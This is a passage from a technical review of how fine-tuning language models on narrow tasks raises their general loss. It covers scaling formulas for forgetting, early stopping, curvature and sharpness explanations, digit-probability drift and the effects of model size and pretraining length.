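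Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on question answering, sentiment, mathematics and code, but they scored these tasks by perplexity, so their results do not show how much general loss accompanies a given gain in accuracy. Bethune and colleagues tracked general loss in their 1,500 runs, but they trained on specialised text rather than a synthetic task. Experiments that teach a model new facts usually test its recall of other facts. For example, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) teaches OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, facts about either 250 or 1,000 invented people, and measures forgetting on 422 real facts that the model already knew, such as where companies are headquartered.

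Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report both recall and general perplexity in *In-Cell Learning*, although their training method is unusual. They started from a compressed copy of Qwen3-1.7B with rounded weights and let each weight change only within the range that rounds to the same value. They trained it on 3,000 synthetic facts in six batches. At the end, the model could recall 31% of all the facts with replay of earlier batches and about 13% without. Its perplexity on WikiText was almost the same, at 12.42 with replay and 12.45 without.

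General perplexity therefore did not show that one version of the model had forgotten most of the invented facts that the other remembered. Wikipedia articles do not mention these facts, so forgetting them need not make the articles harder to predict. This was horizontal forgetting, in which learning one batch of new facts makes the model forget an earlier batch, and a general corpus is a poor test for it.

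Liu and colleagues also warn that some of their training text came from the same corpus as one of their perplexity tests, which made it look as if learning new facts did not raise perplexity. They prefer to quote results on LAMBADA, the passages from novels, which were not in their training text. On LAMBADA, a version of the model that recalled 24% of its new facts had a perplexity about 3 points higher than before it learned them.

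*TFGN* (2026) gives the clearest figures for perplexity at successive stages of training. It trains a model of about 355 million parameters from scratch on prose, then on Python code, mathematics, biomedical text and Chinese, and tests it after each phase. The table shows the results with standard training. The third column converts the change in prose perplexity since the first phase into nats.

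| Latest training phase | Perplexity on prose | Rise in prose loss | Perplexity on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 33.79 | – | 18.44 |
| Python | 65.72 | 0.67 | 2.80 |
| Mathematics | 38.02 | 0.12 | 3.57 |
| Biomedical | 46.05 | 0.31 | 8.28 |
| Chinese | 89.83 | 0.98 | 8.27 |

Training on Python nearly doubled the model's perplexity on prose. Training on mathematics next reversed most of that increase, presumably because mathematical writing contains many ordinary English sentences. Training on Chinese raised perplexity on prose the most but left perplexity on Python unchanged. General perplexity can thus fall as well as rise during a sequence of fine-tuning tasks, and the size of the damage depends on both the latest training data and the test corpus.

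None of these phases was a narrow synthetic task. Training on arithmetic might raise the loss on prose at least as much as the same amount of training on Python, because lines of digits contain even less English than Python code does. But a model may need far less training to learn addition than to learn Python, which would limit the damage.

### After accuracy levels off

Further training still changes a model that already gets nearly every sum right. Suppose the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99. It will almost always pick the right digit, so its accuracy can barely improve, but its loss is still 0.010 nats per digit. Training continues to raise the probability because this lowers the loss, which falls to 0.001 nats at a probability of 0.999.

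This push weakens because the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining error. But Marek et al. and Reynolds both used versions of Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so small gradients can still produce sizeable changes in the weights. Reynolds limited this by lowering the learning rate during the run.

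Training on the questions can also keep the weights moving. If the loss covers the whole line, it includes the question's digits, which are unpredictable, so their gradients never fall to zero. These gradients push the weights in a slightly different direction with each batch without improving the model's addition.

No experiment described here measured how this continued movement affects general loss after a model has mastered arithmetic. The nearest evidence comes from Kalajdzievski, who fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on language data and found that forgetting grew as a shifted power law in the number of updates, a curve that never reaches a plateau. If the same holds for arithmetic, a run that continues long after accuracy has levelled off will keep damaging general prediction for almost no gain.

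Stopping at that point would avoid only the later damage. In Reynolds's run on equations and in the experiment with invented people, much of the forgetting happened while the model was still learning the new task.

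## How much does general loss rise with more data and more training?

General loss usually rises fastest at the start of fine-tuning, and it rises further with more fine-tuning data. The most thorough measurements on small models come from 1,500 runs by Bethune and colleagues, who also fitted a formula that predicts the rise from model size and the number of fine-tuning tokens. The formula describes runs stopped when performance on the new task was best, so it also helps show what early stopping can achieve.

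### 1,500 fine-tuning runs

The five models had 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained them on RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web pages, using roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They took the fine-tuning text from 12 domains of The Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, emails, computer code and parliamentary debates. To imitate a shortage of specialised text, they cut each domain down to five sizes: 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million and 30 million tokens. They also tried five shares of general text in the mix, from zero to 5%. The combinations of model, domain, dataset size and mix make 1,500 runs.

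Every run lasted 12,000 steps. For the smallest model, which the researchers trained on batches of 32 windows of 1,024 tokens, that is about 13 passes through the largest dataset and 1,300 through the smallest. All the runs were therefore long enough to overfit, which made the held-out loss curve U-shaped.

The researchers recorded the pretraining loss at the lowest point of this U, so all their figures for forgetting come from models that had not yet overfit. Training for longer would cause more forgetting than these figures show and would also make the model worse at the task.

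### A formula for the damage

The pretraining loss at that step fits this law:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, so repeated passes over the data don't increase it. N is the number of model parameters, and p is the fraction of general text in the training mix, so 1% is 0.01. The researchers fitted the other five constants separately for each domain, using 125 runs per domain.

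| Constant | What it controls | Range over the 12 domains |
|---|---|---|
| A | The overall scale of the damage | 2.4 to 1,523 |
| β | How fast the damage grows with more data | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| α | How fast the damage shrinks with a larger model | 0.32 to 0.81 |
| B | How much general text in the mix helps | 263 to 9,135 |
| E | A rise that remains however small the rest becomes | 0.05 to 0.06 nats |

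β is always below 1, so damage grows more slowly than the data. Doubling the data multiplies the middle term by 2^β, which raises it by 7% for Wikipedia articles (the lowest β) and 39% for old books (the highest).

More data makes forgetting worse, even though it usually makes a better model. Bethune and colleagues explain that a larger dataset takes longer to overfit, so the held-out loss reaches its lowest point later, when the model has drifted further from the base model. On this account, dataset size D matters mainly because it sets how long the training lasts.

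The number of distinct examples may matter as well as training time. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of extending the training of Olmo 3 7B. More passes over a small dataset lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, less than training on more distinct examples did. A plausible reason is that a model that has nearly memorised its data has little left to learn from it, so later passes change the model less.

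### A worked example

One of the 12 domains, DeepMind Mathematics, is close to a narrow synthetic task. It is the program-generated collection from which Reynolds took equations. It contains many kinds of problem, so it is broader than three-digit addition, and Bethune and colleagues measured loss on it rather than task accuracy. Its constants are A = 389, B = 9,135, α = 0.74, β = 0.44 and E = 0.06, with D and N as plain counts, not thousands or millions.

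For the 41-million-parameter model, with 3 million tokens of mathematics and no general text, the calculation is:

D^β = 3,000,000^0.44 ≈ 708

N^α = 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 430,000

rise in loss ≈ 389 × 708 / 430,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.70 nats

A rise of 0.70 nats doubles the general perplexity. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, N^α is about 5.5 million, so the middle term shrinks to 0.05 and the total rise is 0.11 nats, which makes perplexity 12% higher.

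With 1% general text in the mix, 1 + B × p is about 92. In the formula, this has the same effect as giving the model 92 times as many parameters. The small model's loss then rises by only 0.08 nats, and its perplexity by 9%. The same calculation for other domains, again with 3 million tokens, gives these rises in nats:

| Fine-tuning text | 41M model | 41M model, 1% general text | 1.27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
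| Mathematics problems | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Scientific papers | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Computer code | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Web pages | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without general text in the training data, fine-tuning the small model on mathematics raises its general loss about five times as much as fine-tuning it on web pages, which resemble the pretraining data. The choice of domain makes little difference for the large model, or for the small one once a little general text is added.

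The small model's general loss rises much more when it is fine-tuned on more data. It rises by 0.29 nats with 300,000 tokens of mathematics and by 1.82 nats with 30 million, enough to multiply perplexity by about six. The large model's loss rises by 0.08 and 0.20 nats with the same amounts of data.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula predicts the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of 0.49% across the domains and 0.71% for mathematics. These are percentages of the whole loss, not of the rise. If the loss is around 3 nats, 0.71% of it is about 0.02 nats, which hardly matters for a rise of 0.70 but is about a fifth of a rise of 0.11. Bethune and colleagues also tried a version that ignored the base model's loss, and its average error was still only 1.05%, so a small percentage error is easier to achieve than it sounds. The paper also rounds the exponents to two decimal places,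 so the middle term in the calculations above could be off by nearly a fifth.

As a harder test, the researchers fitted the constants only on models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models with 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83%. This makes the formula useful for planning large runs from small ones, since a run with the 334-million-parameter model took under half an hour on four GPUs, while one with the largest model could take seven hours on eight.

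The constant E may not measure forgetting of the usual kind. During pretraining the researchers gradually lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, which reduces the loss. They then fine-tuned at a constant rate of one thirtieth of the peak, more than three times the final pretraining rate. They argue that this jump would undo some of that reduction in loss even if all the fine-tuning text were general, which would explain why E is nearly the same in every domain. None of their 1,500 runs used only general text, so they did not test this directly. If they are right, more than half of the large model's 0.11-nat rise came from the learning rate rather than the mathematics text. Training a copy of the base model on general text at the same rate would separate the two effects.

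Differences in learning rate and pretraining also complicate the comparison between models. The researchers fine-tuned the two largest models at less than a third of the learning rate they used for the smaller ones, because the largest had a lower peak rate in pretraining. The larger models also had more pretraining text. The constant α therefore combines the effects of size, pretraining and learning rate, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.11 nats may overstate the effect of size alone.

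For a task such as three-digit addition, the main difficulty is choosing D. With freshly generated sums there is no fixed dataset to overfit, so the held-out loss may never start rising. The formula depends on that turning point, so it can't be used to predict the damage in a run without one. Predicting that damage requires a curve of general loss against training steps.

### The rise step by step

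Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted such a curve. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web pages, then switched to a collection of more specialised knowledge and followed the general loss throughout. They compared it with the loss of a model that had simply continued training on web pages. The gap between the two, with the symbols renamed here to avoid confusion with Bethune and colleagues' constants, is:

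gap = C × (1 − (1 + k × S)^(−γ))

S is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps since the switch. At a constant learning rate, it is the number of steps times that rate. C, k and γ are fitted constants. The gap starts at zero, grows quickly, and then flattens as it approaches C.

Wang and colleagues expect that, after enough steps, the model's general loss will match that of a model trained only on the new text from the beginning, so the benefit of the original pretraining will have disappeared. When the new text consists of encyclopedic articles, the damage is fairly mild, because a model trained on such articles can still predict web pages to some extent. A model trained only on sums would predict English very badly, so the ceiling for a narrow synthetic task is probably very high, and general loss could rise a long way before the curve flattens.

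General loss can also fall again after rising. Wang and colleagues describe three patterns: a continuous rise, a rise followed by a partial recovery, and a rise followed by a fall below the original loss. The last two occur when the base model had too little pretraining or the new text resembles the old, because the new text then teaches the model things that also help with general text. Training on sums teaches it very little that helps with general text.

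Wang and colleagues report the same gap for all their model sizes, whereas size has a large effect in Bethune and colleagues' formula. The two results are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues compared models under otherwise identical settings, while Bethune and colleagues stopped each model at its own best step and used different learning rates for different sizes.

Longer training also raises the general loss of much larger models. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained public Pythia models on Korean text and measured the rise in loss on English and code. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens, the rise grew from 0.238 to 0.305 nats for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats for a 12-billion-parameter one. If these increases follow a power law, the exponents are about 0.18 and 0.39, both within the range of Bethune and colleagues'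 β. This is a rough check because there are only two points for each model.

In another of their results, loss rose much more steeply with more data. The loss of a 410-million-parameter model rose by 0.08 nats after 40 million tokens of code and by 1.27 nats after 400 million. This comparison is less reliable because the test text and learning rate may have differed between the two runs. Han and colleagues also found that the number of tokens doesn't predict the rise in loss well if the learning rate changes. After 40 million tokens of Korean, a 160-million-parameter model's loss rose by 3.1 nats at one learning rate and by 1.4 nats at a tenth of that rate.

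### Forgetting against task loss

All these curves plot damage against data or training time. Kalajdzievski instead plotted it against progress on the new task, and drew a pessimistic conclusion. The experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat using LoRA with six ranks from 8 to 256. The rank of LoRA's added matrices sets the number of trainable parameters. One dataset was OpenOrca, the set of instructions with answers, and the other was 100 news articles published after the model's release. Each run lasted 260 steps, and the analysis left out the first 50.

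Forgetting, as the cross-entropy with the base model's predictions on Wikipedia articles, rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new task fell:

OpenOrca: forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × task loss

News: forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × task loss

Each reduction of 0.1 nats in task loss therefore came with about 0.17 nats more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles. The fitted lines accounted for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation in forgetting, respectively. The points for different ranks fell close to the same line, so training fewer parameters reduced forgetting mainly by reducing learning.

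Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of steps n and the number of trained parameters P:

forgetting = s − c × ((a / P)^α + (b / n)^β)^ρ

This is a shifted power law, with constants that differ between the two datasets. With the OpenOrca constants, the law gives forgetting at rank 8, which has about 20 million trained parameters, as 0.71 nats after 50 steps and 0.87 after 260. (The paper's appendix gives rank 8 about 640 million parameters, but its count for rank 2,500 implies that 640 million is the figure for rank 256.) At rank 256, which has 32 times as many trained parameters, the law gives 0.92 after 260 steps. As in Wang and colleagues' curve, forgetting rises steeply at first and then more slowly. At rank 8, it approaches a limit just under 0.99.

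Kalajdzievski concluded from the straight line that neither early stopping nor changing the number of trained parameters can prevent forgetting. A run that stops sooner forgets less but ends at a higher task loss, so it is at a different point on the same line. Kalajdzievski's claim is that choosing when to stop cannot, by itself, reduce forgetting at a given task loss.

The evidence for even this narrower claim is limited, because it comes from one model and short runs with no general text in the training mix. In an appendix, Kalajdzievski checked whether the OpenOrca line also fitted other ways of fine-tuning, including training all the weights, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains about a million parameters. The line's R² dropped to 0.19, mainly because it underestimated forgetting for IA3 and top-three-layer training. The law based on steps and parameters fitted much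 better, with an R² of 0.87.

Two other comparisons suggest that models with similar task performance can forget different amounts. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but it can forget more at high learning rates. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* compares two training runs in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more accuracy on earlier abilities.

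Bethune and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. Adding 1% general text to the fine-tuning data cut the small model's predicted rise in general loss from fine-tuning on mathematics from 0.70 to 0.08 nats, and barely changed the loss on mathematics itself. So most of the forgetting can be avoided at a given task loss, though not by stopping early.

### What stopping early can save

Bethune and colleagues' formula describes models that stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, but it still gives a doubling of general perplexity for the small model fine-tuned on mathematics. Marek and colleagues also used early stopping, with a low learning rate, when they fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Standard fine-tuning still made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text.

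If training stops even sooner, the model learns less of the task, and this may not prevent much forgetting if the forgetting happens early. In the runs in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* where forgetting was severe, it began early in training, so the paper concludes that fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it.

The case for early stopping is stronger when a model has already learned its task. In that case, Kalajdzievski's two laws make different predictions. In the earlier example, the loss on answer digits falls from 0.010 to 0.001 nats after accuracy has levelled off. The OpenOrca line predicts that such a small improvement would add less than 0.02 nats of forgetting, however many steps it took. The law based on steps predicts an increase of about 0.05 nats between steps 260 and 1,000, whether or not the task loss improves. Kalajdzievski's experiments could not distinguish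 these possibilities, because in runs that short, more steps generally also meant a lower task loss.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs with synthetic data in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions, for example three out of six. A program generated new sequences at every step, so the models could not overfit a fixed dataset.

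The loss on sequences made with the dropped expansions rose early in fine-tuning and kept rising as the loss on the new data settled near its lowest possible value. A model that no longer produced the dropped expansions could still use them as context for predicting what came next. It lost that ability too, but only after many times more steps.

On this evidence, forgetting can continue long after a model has learned its task, as the law based on steps predicts. Stopping when the task loss leveled off would have been too late to prevent the first kind of damage, but it would have prevented the second. This fine-tuning removed rules and taught no new ones, so the timing could differ for a model that has to learn addition. Luo and colleagues did see a similar separation in a model they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

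*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* looked for warning signs of forgetting that don't require testing the model's earlier abilities. It tracked how far the weights moved and how the loss on the new task changed during training. Neither differed noticeably between runs with severe forgetting and those without it, so knowing when to stop training still requires measuring forgetting directly.

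## Why does training on one task change predictions on unrelated text?

French attributed forgetting in early networks to shared weights, which language models also have. Digits and ordinary words pass through the same layers and the same final matrix, which produces the probabilities for all tokens, so a training step on sums also slightly changes the predictions for ordinary text. Whether this raises the general loss depends on which way the weights move and how steeply the loss rises in that direction.

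### One small step

In gradient descent, the simplest training method, each step moves the weights against the gradient of the task loss. Call this gradient t, and call the gradient of the general loss g. Each is a list with one slope per weight. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the weights by −ηt. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on general loss:

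change in general loss ≈ −η (g · t) + ½ η² (tᵀ H t)

The first-order term depends on g · t, the overlap between the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. This term lowers the general loss if the overlap is positive, meaning that similar weight changes would reduce both losses, and raises it if the overlap is negative. In the second-order term, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the general loss, and tᵀHt measures how strongly that loss curves upwards along the step. The formula also works for Adam, with Adam's actual step in place of ηt.

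The overlap term is proportional to the learning rate and the curvature term to its square, so one would expect overlap to matter more when steps are small. But pretraining reduces the general loss until it has almost no slope left. Near such a minimum g is close to zero, so the overlap term nearly vanishes and most of the change comes from curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply this argument to a whole fine-tuning run:

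rise in general loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

The one-step bound in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* likewise has one term that grows with the learning rate and another that grows with its square.

Base models are rarely at an exact minimum, so the overlap term can still matter. It would explain the cases where Wang and colleagues saw the general loss fall below its original level.

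Even at an exact minimum of the general loss, the slope is zero only on average across words, so a single training step on sums can noticeably change the predictions for individual words while the general loss hardly changes.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its general loss, measured from its lowest point, is ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Pretraining has left both weights at zero, which is the minimum. The new task needs a + b = 1, so let the task loss be ½(a + b − 1)². The general loss is 100 times as sensitive to a as to b, but the task loss has the same slope for both, so gradient descent always moves them by equal amounts. These are the first steps with a learning rate of 0.1:

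| Step | a and b | Task loss | Rise from overlap | Rise from curvature | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.301 |

The general loss rises in the first step entirely because of curvature. After that, the weights are no longer at its minimum, so the loss has a slope, and the next steps move up that slope. Training ends at a = b = 0.5, where the task loss is zero and the general loss is 1.26.

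Every other pair of weights that adds up to 1 solves the task equally well. The least harmful pair is a ≈ 0.01 and b ≈ 0.99, with a general loss of 0.05. Gradient descent doesn't find it because the task loss is zero at both solutions and doesn't measure the general loss. With a smaller learning rate, gradient descent would take more steps to reach the same harmful solution.

The harmless solution is also farther from the starting point (0.99 instead of 0.71), but it lies in a direction about 50 times flatter. Distance alone therefore predicts damage poorly. This may be why *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that weights moved about as far in runs with little forgetting as in runs with severe forgetting.

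The example guarantees a harmless solution by including a weight that hardly affects the general loss. A real model has far more weights, and so far more ways to solve a task. But a small model that needs nearly all its capacity for ordinary text may have few ways left to change its weights without affecting the general loss much.

### Where the approximations fail

Watts and colleagues tested the curvature formula on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. Even with the actual weight changes from each run as input, the formula usually overestimated the resulting general loss. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew at higher ones, so the formula is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

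The overlap term is more useful for individual facts, since a model's confidence in one answer usually has a slope. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to use it to put an upper limit on the probability that fine-tuning would make a model forget a particular fact. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, using plain gradient descent on small batches for 40 or 80 steps. For each of 64 facts, they tracked the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero.

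The researchers measured how sensitive each margin was by nudging the weights at various points in a reference run and replaying the rest of it. The resulting first-order model predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at the lowest learning rate. But five predictions about forgetting that they had registered in advance all failed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one for which they had validated the first-order model.

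They then derived an upper bound on the probability that a fact's margin, as the first-order model describes it, falls to a boundary just above zero:

bound = exp(−m² / (2 × (V + c × m / 3))), where m = d − R

Here d is the smallest distance between the margin and the boundary during the reference run, V is the estimated variance from the random order of the training batches, and c is the largest effect one step can have. R is an upper limit on the error from changes in the margin's sensitivity during the run. The bound applies only if R is smaller than d, and a fact counts as certified if its bound is below 5%.

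Across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, a simplified bound that ignored R certified 81% of the facts that had survived the reference run. But in 14 of the combinations, the model forgot some certified facts, 34 in total, significantly more often than the bound allowed. R was at least as large as d in every case. The complete bound certified only 24% of the facts, but the models forgot none of them in 34,256 checks. Most of the facts it excluded also survived, so the complete bound is very cautious.

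These bounds don't extend to ordinary fine-tuning with Adam, where the first-order model stopped being reliable after about ten steps. They also cover individual facts, so they can't bound the rise in general perplexity.

### Sharpness as a cause

If the curvature formula is right, a sharper model should forget more when its weights move the same distance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence linking sharpness to forgetting in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*. They compared a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions with two copies trained further on other datasets. The average of their three sharpness measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 in one copy and 78.5 in the other, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.5% to 33.5% and 23.3%. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and because the researchers measured sharpness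 after the further training, that training may have increased the sharpness without the sharpness causing the forgetting.

Li and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that favours flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Further training with the standard method lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests from 51.9 to 45.2, whereas training with SAM left it at 52.2. But SAM needs about twice as much computation per step, so to equalise total computation the researchers gave it one pass through the data and the standard method two. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less training. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model showed little forgetting with either method, but it scored only 23% on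 MMLU to begin with, which is no better than guessing.

Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed sharpness before fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either SAM or AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. In the 60-million-parameter model, learning code raised the general loss by about 0.5 nats after pretraining with AdamW (a 65% rise in perplexity) and 0.1 nats after SAM (11%). Models pretrained with SAM also forgot less when the base models had the same general loss, so SAM's advantage did not come from weaker pretraining.

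Two other results support the idea that sharpness contributes to forgetting. Higher learning rates in pretraining, which also made the models flatter in the direction of fine-tuning, reduced forgetting even when they made the base model worse. The SAM models also lost less performance when the researchers added random noise to their weights. The noise carried no training signal, so the damage in that test came only from moving the weights. Sharpness grew during pretraining, but more slowly with SAM.

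Sharpness does not explain all forgetting. When Watts and colleagues used SAM for the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, it reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but did not help after fine-tuning on music.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measured how large a step on new data can be before it raises the general loss. If the gradients overlap, a small step lowers the general loss and a larger one raises it. According to the one-step formula, the change from helpful to harmful comes at this learning rate:

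critical learning rate = 2 (g · t) / (tᵀ H t)

They defined relative critical sharpness as 2 divided by this rate, which they found by trying steps of different sizes. When they computed the step for a 7-billion-parameter model from mostly mathematical text, the sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for their other tests, so the largest harmless step was about a tenth as long. By the formula, steep curvature, a small overlap, or both can produce a high value, so this measure doesn't isolate curvature as a cause.

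### Digits in ordinary sentences

When a model is fine-tuned on sums, nearly every correct token is a digit, so the model is likely to start giving digits more probability everywhere, including in sentences without numbers.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how such a habit can spread. A language model makes each prediction from a hidden state, a list of numbers it computes from the text so far. Hidden states for different texts have a lot in common, so an update that changes one moves many others in the same direction. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on all the new examples push the model towards the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, and its predictions on other text shift that way too.

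The paper tests this on a model trained on facts about invented people. When the new answers came from only one part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts with answers in the other part collapsed, but it faded slowly when the new answers covered both parts. Subtracting the common shift from the hidden states eliminated the collapse. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a model's outputs change well before the internal representations behind them. When a model is trained on sums, the new answers use only ten tokens, so the common shift could be especially strong.

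Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish this kind of gradual drift, which they call erosion, from collision, in which a few updates strongly contradict the model's confident predictions. They detect collisions with a quantity called energy:

energy = (1 − probability of the correct token)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens

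A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has an energy of 0.90. If it gives 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the correct one, the energy is about 1.79. Excluding tokens with energies above 1.5 or 1.8 from training reduced the damage to general abilities and changed accuracy on the new task, school mathematics problems, by at most 2.6 points. But it did not stop erosion. On multiple-choice questions, the model kept shifting probability from the answer letters to openings such as "To solve this", which were common in its new training data. Once a model knows the format of a sum, it is usually unsure of the next digit rather than confidently wrong, so narrow training on arithmetic probably causes more erosion than collision.

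Fine-tuning can raise a model's scores for task-related tokens even in unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, before and after fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, the tokens with the largest gains on general text included "Cake", "culinary" and "Script". Word fragments in capital letters also gained, because the training documents had headings in capitals.

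A large increase in a token's logit can have almost no effect on general loss if the token remains improbable. If the probability of "cake" in a sentence about ferries rises tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the other tokens lose almost nothing. But if fine-tuning moves 10% of the probability to digits at every position in a text without numbers, and all other tokens shrink in proportion, the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Bethune and colleagues' formula gives a rise of 0.70 nats for a small model fine-tuned on mathematics. Digits would have to take about half of the probability at every position to produce that rise alone.

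We can test for this kind of damage because a fixed penalty on digits would reverse it. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, compared 14 pairs of base models and models derived from them, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Yang fitted a fixed bonus or penalty for each of the 4,096 most common tokens, then measured how much more this correction reduced the derived model's loss than the base model's. By this measure, the correction recovered less than 10% of the rise in loss on web text in every pair. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained further on mathematics, it recovered less than 1% of a 0.80-nat rise.

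Yang also tried correcting the models' overall confidence by dividing all the logits by a constant. Together, the two corrections recovered up to 36% of the rise in models trained to follow instructions, but only about 1% in those trained on mathematics. Even 36% is not clear evidence of a changed output habit, because in a small simulation the same kind of correction recovered 29% of the damage from random noise in the weights.

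Most of the rise in these models therefore seems to depend on context, with different words losing probability in different sentences. But the mathematical text they were trained on was much more varied than lines of digits, so a model fine-tuned only on sums could have a larger fixed bias. One could test this by adding up the probabilities of all the digits at each position in ordinary text, before and after fine-tuning. Because the general loss is an average over tokens, one could also divide its rise exactly among digits, names, common words and other groups. None of these studies made either measurement for a model fine-tuned on arithmetic.

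## Do smaller or longer-pretrained models forget more?

In the best-controlled experiments, smaller models forget more than larger ones that started with the same general loss, and a model of a given size forgets more after longer pretraining. The two main explanations are that a small model trained on a great deal of text may have no spare capacity for anything new, or that long pretraining may leave its weights easier to disturb. Better training could make the weights less fragile, but some forgetting would be unavoidable if the model lacked capacity.

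### Running out of room

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a modern language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters would hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. For a given amount of pretraining compute, training on about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter produces the best base model, but developers often train small models on far more, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models need little compute to run. According to the capacity argument, such a model is nearly full, so it can't take in new information without overwriting some of the old.

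To test this, the researchers pretrained one 6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). They fine-tuned both on Spanish, penalizing KL divergence from the base model's predictions on text the base model had generated. The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty just shifted the balance between the two languages.

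The researchers also pretrained models of this size on various mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. None reached a low loss on both languages, whereas learning both word lists together had helped in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments.

Marek and colleagues did not measure how much information the models stored, so how full they were is an inference from their behaviour. Comparing the amount of training text with the model's capacity can't settle it either. At a loss of 3.2 nats (4.6 bits) per token, even the shorter run's 120 million tokens carry about 550 million bits, more than 20 times what the model can hold. Neither model could have stored its text word for word, so how full each one was depends on how much room the general patterns take up.

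There is also far more to learn in Spanish than in a narrow synthetic task. The same researchers' 2-million-parameter model had room for all four digit tasks. A nearly full model might therefore need to lose very little English to learn addition. If so, most of the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning on sums would have a cause other than limited capacity.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Larger models usually have a lower general loss before fine-tuning, so forgetting is hard to compare across sizes. Marek and colleagues therefore pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each on Spanish to the same target loss. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small models then failed to reach the target. Larger models forgot less.

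They found the same in models pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematical text. At equal pretraining loss, larger models forgot less with or without the penalty, but the penalty made much more difference than size.

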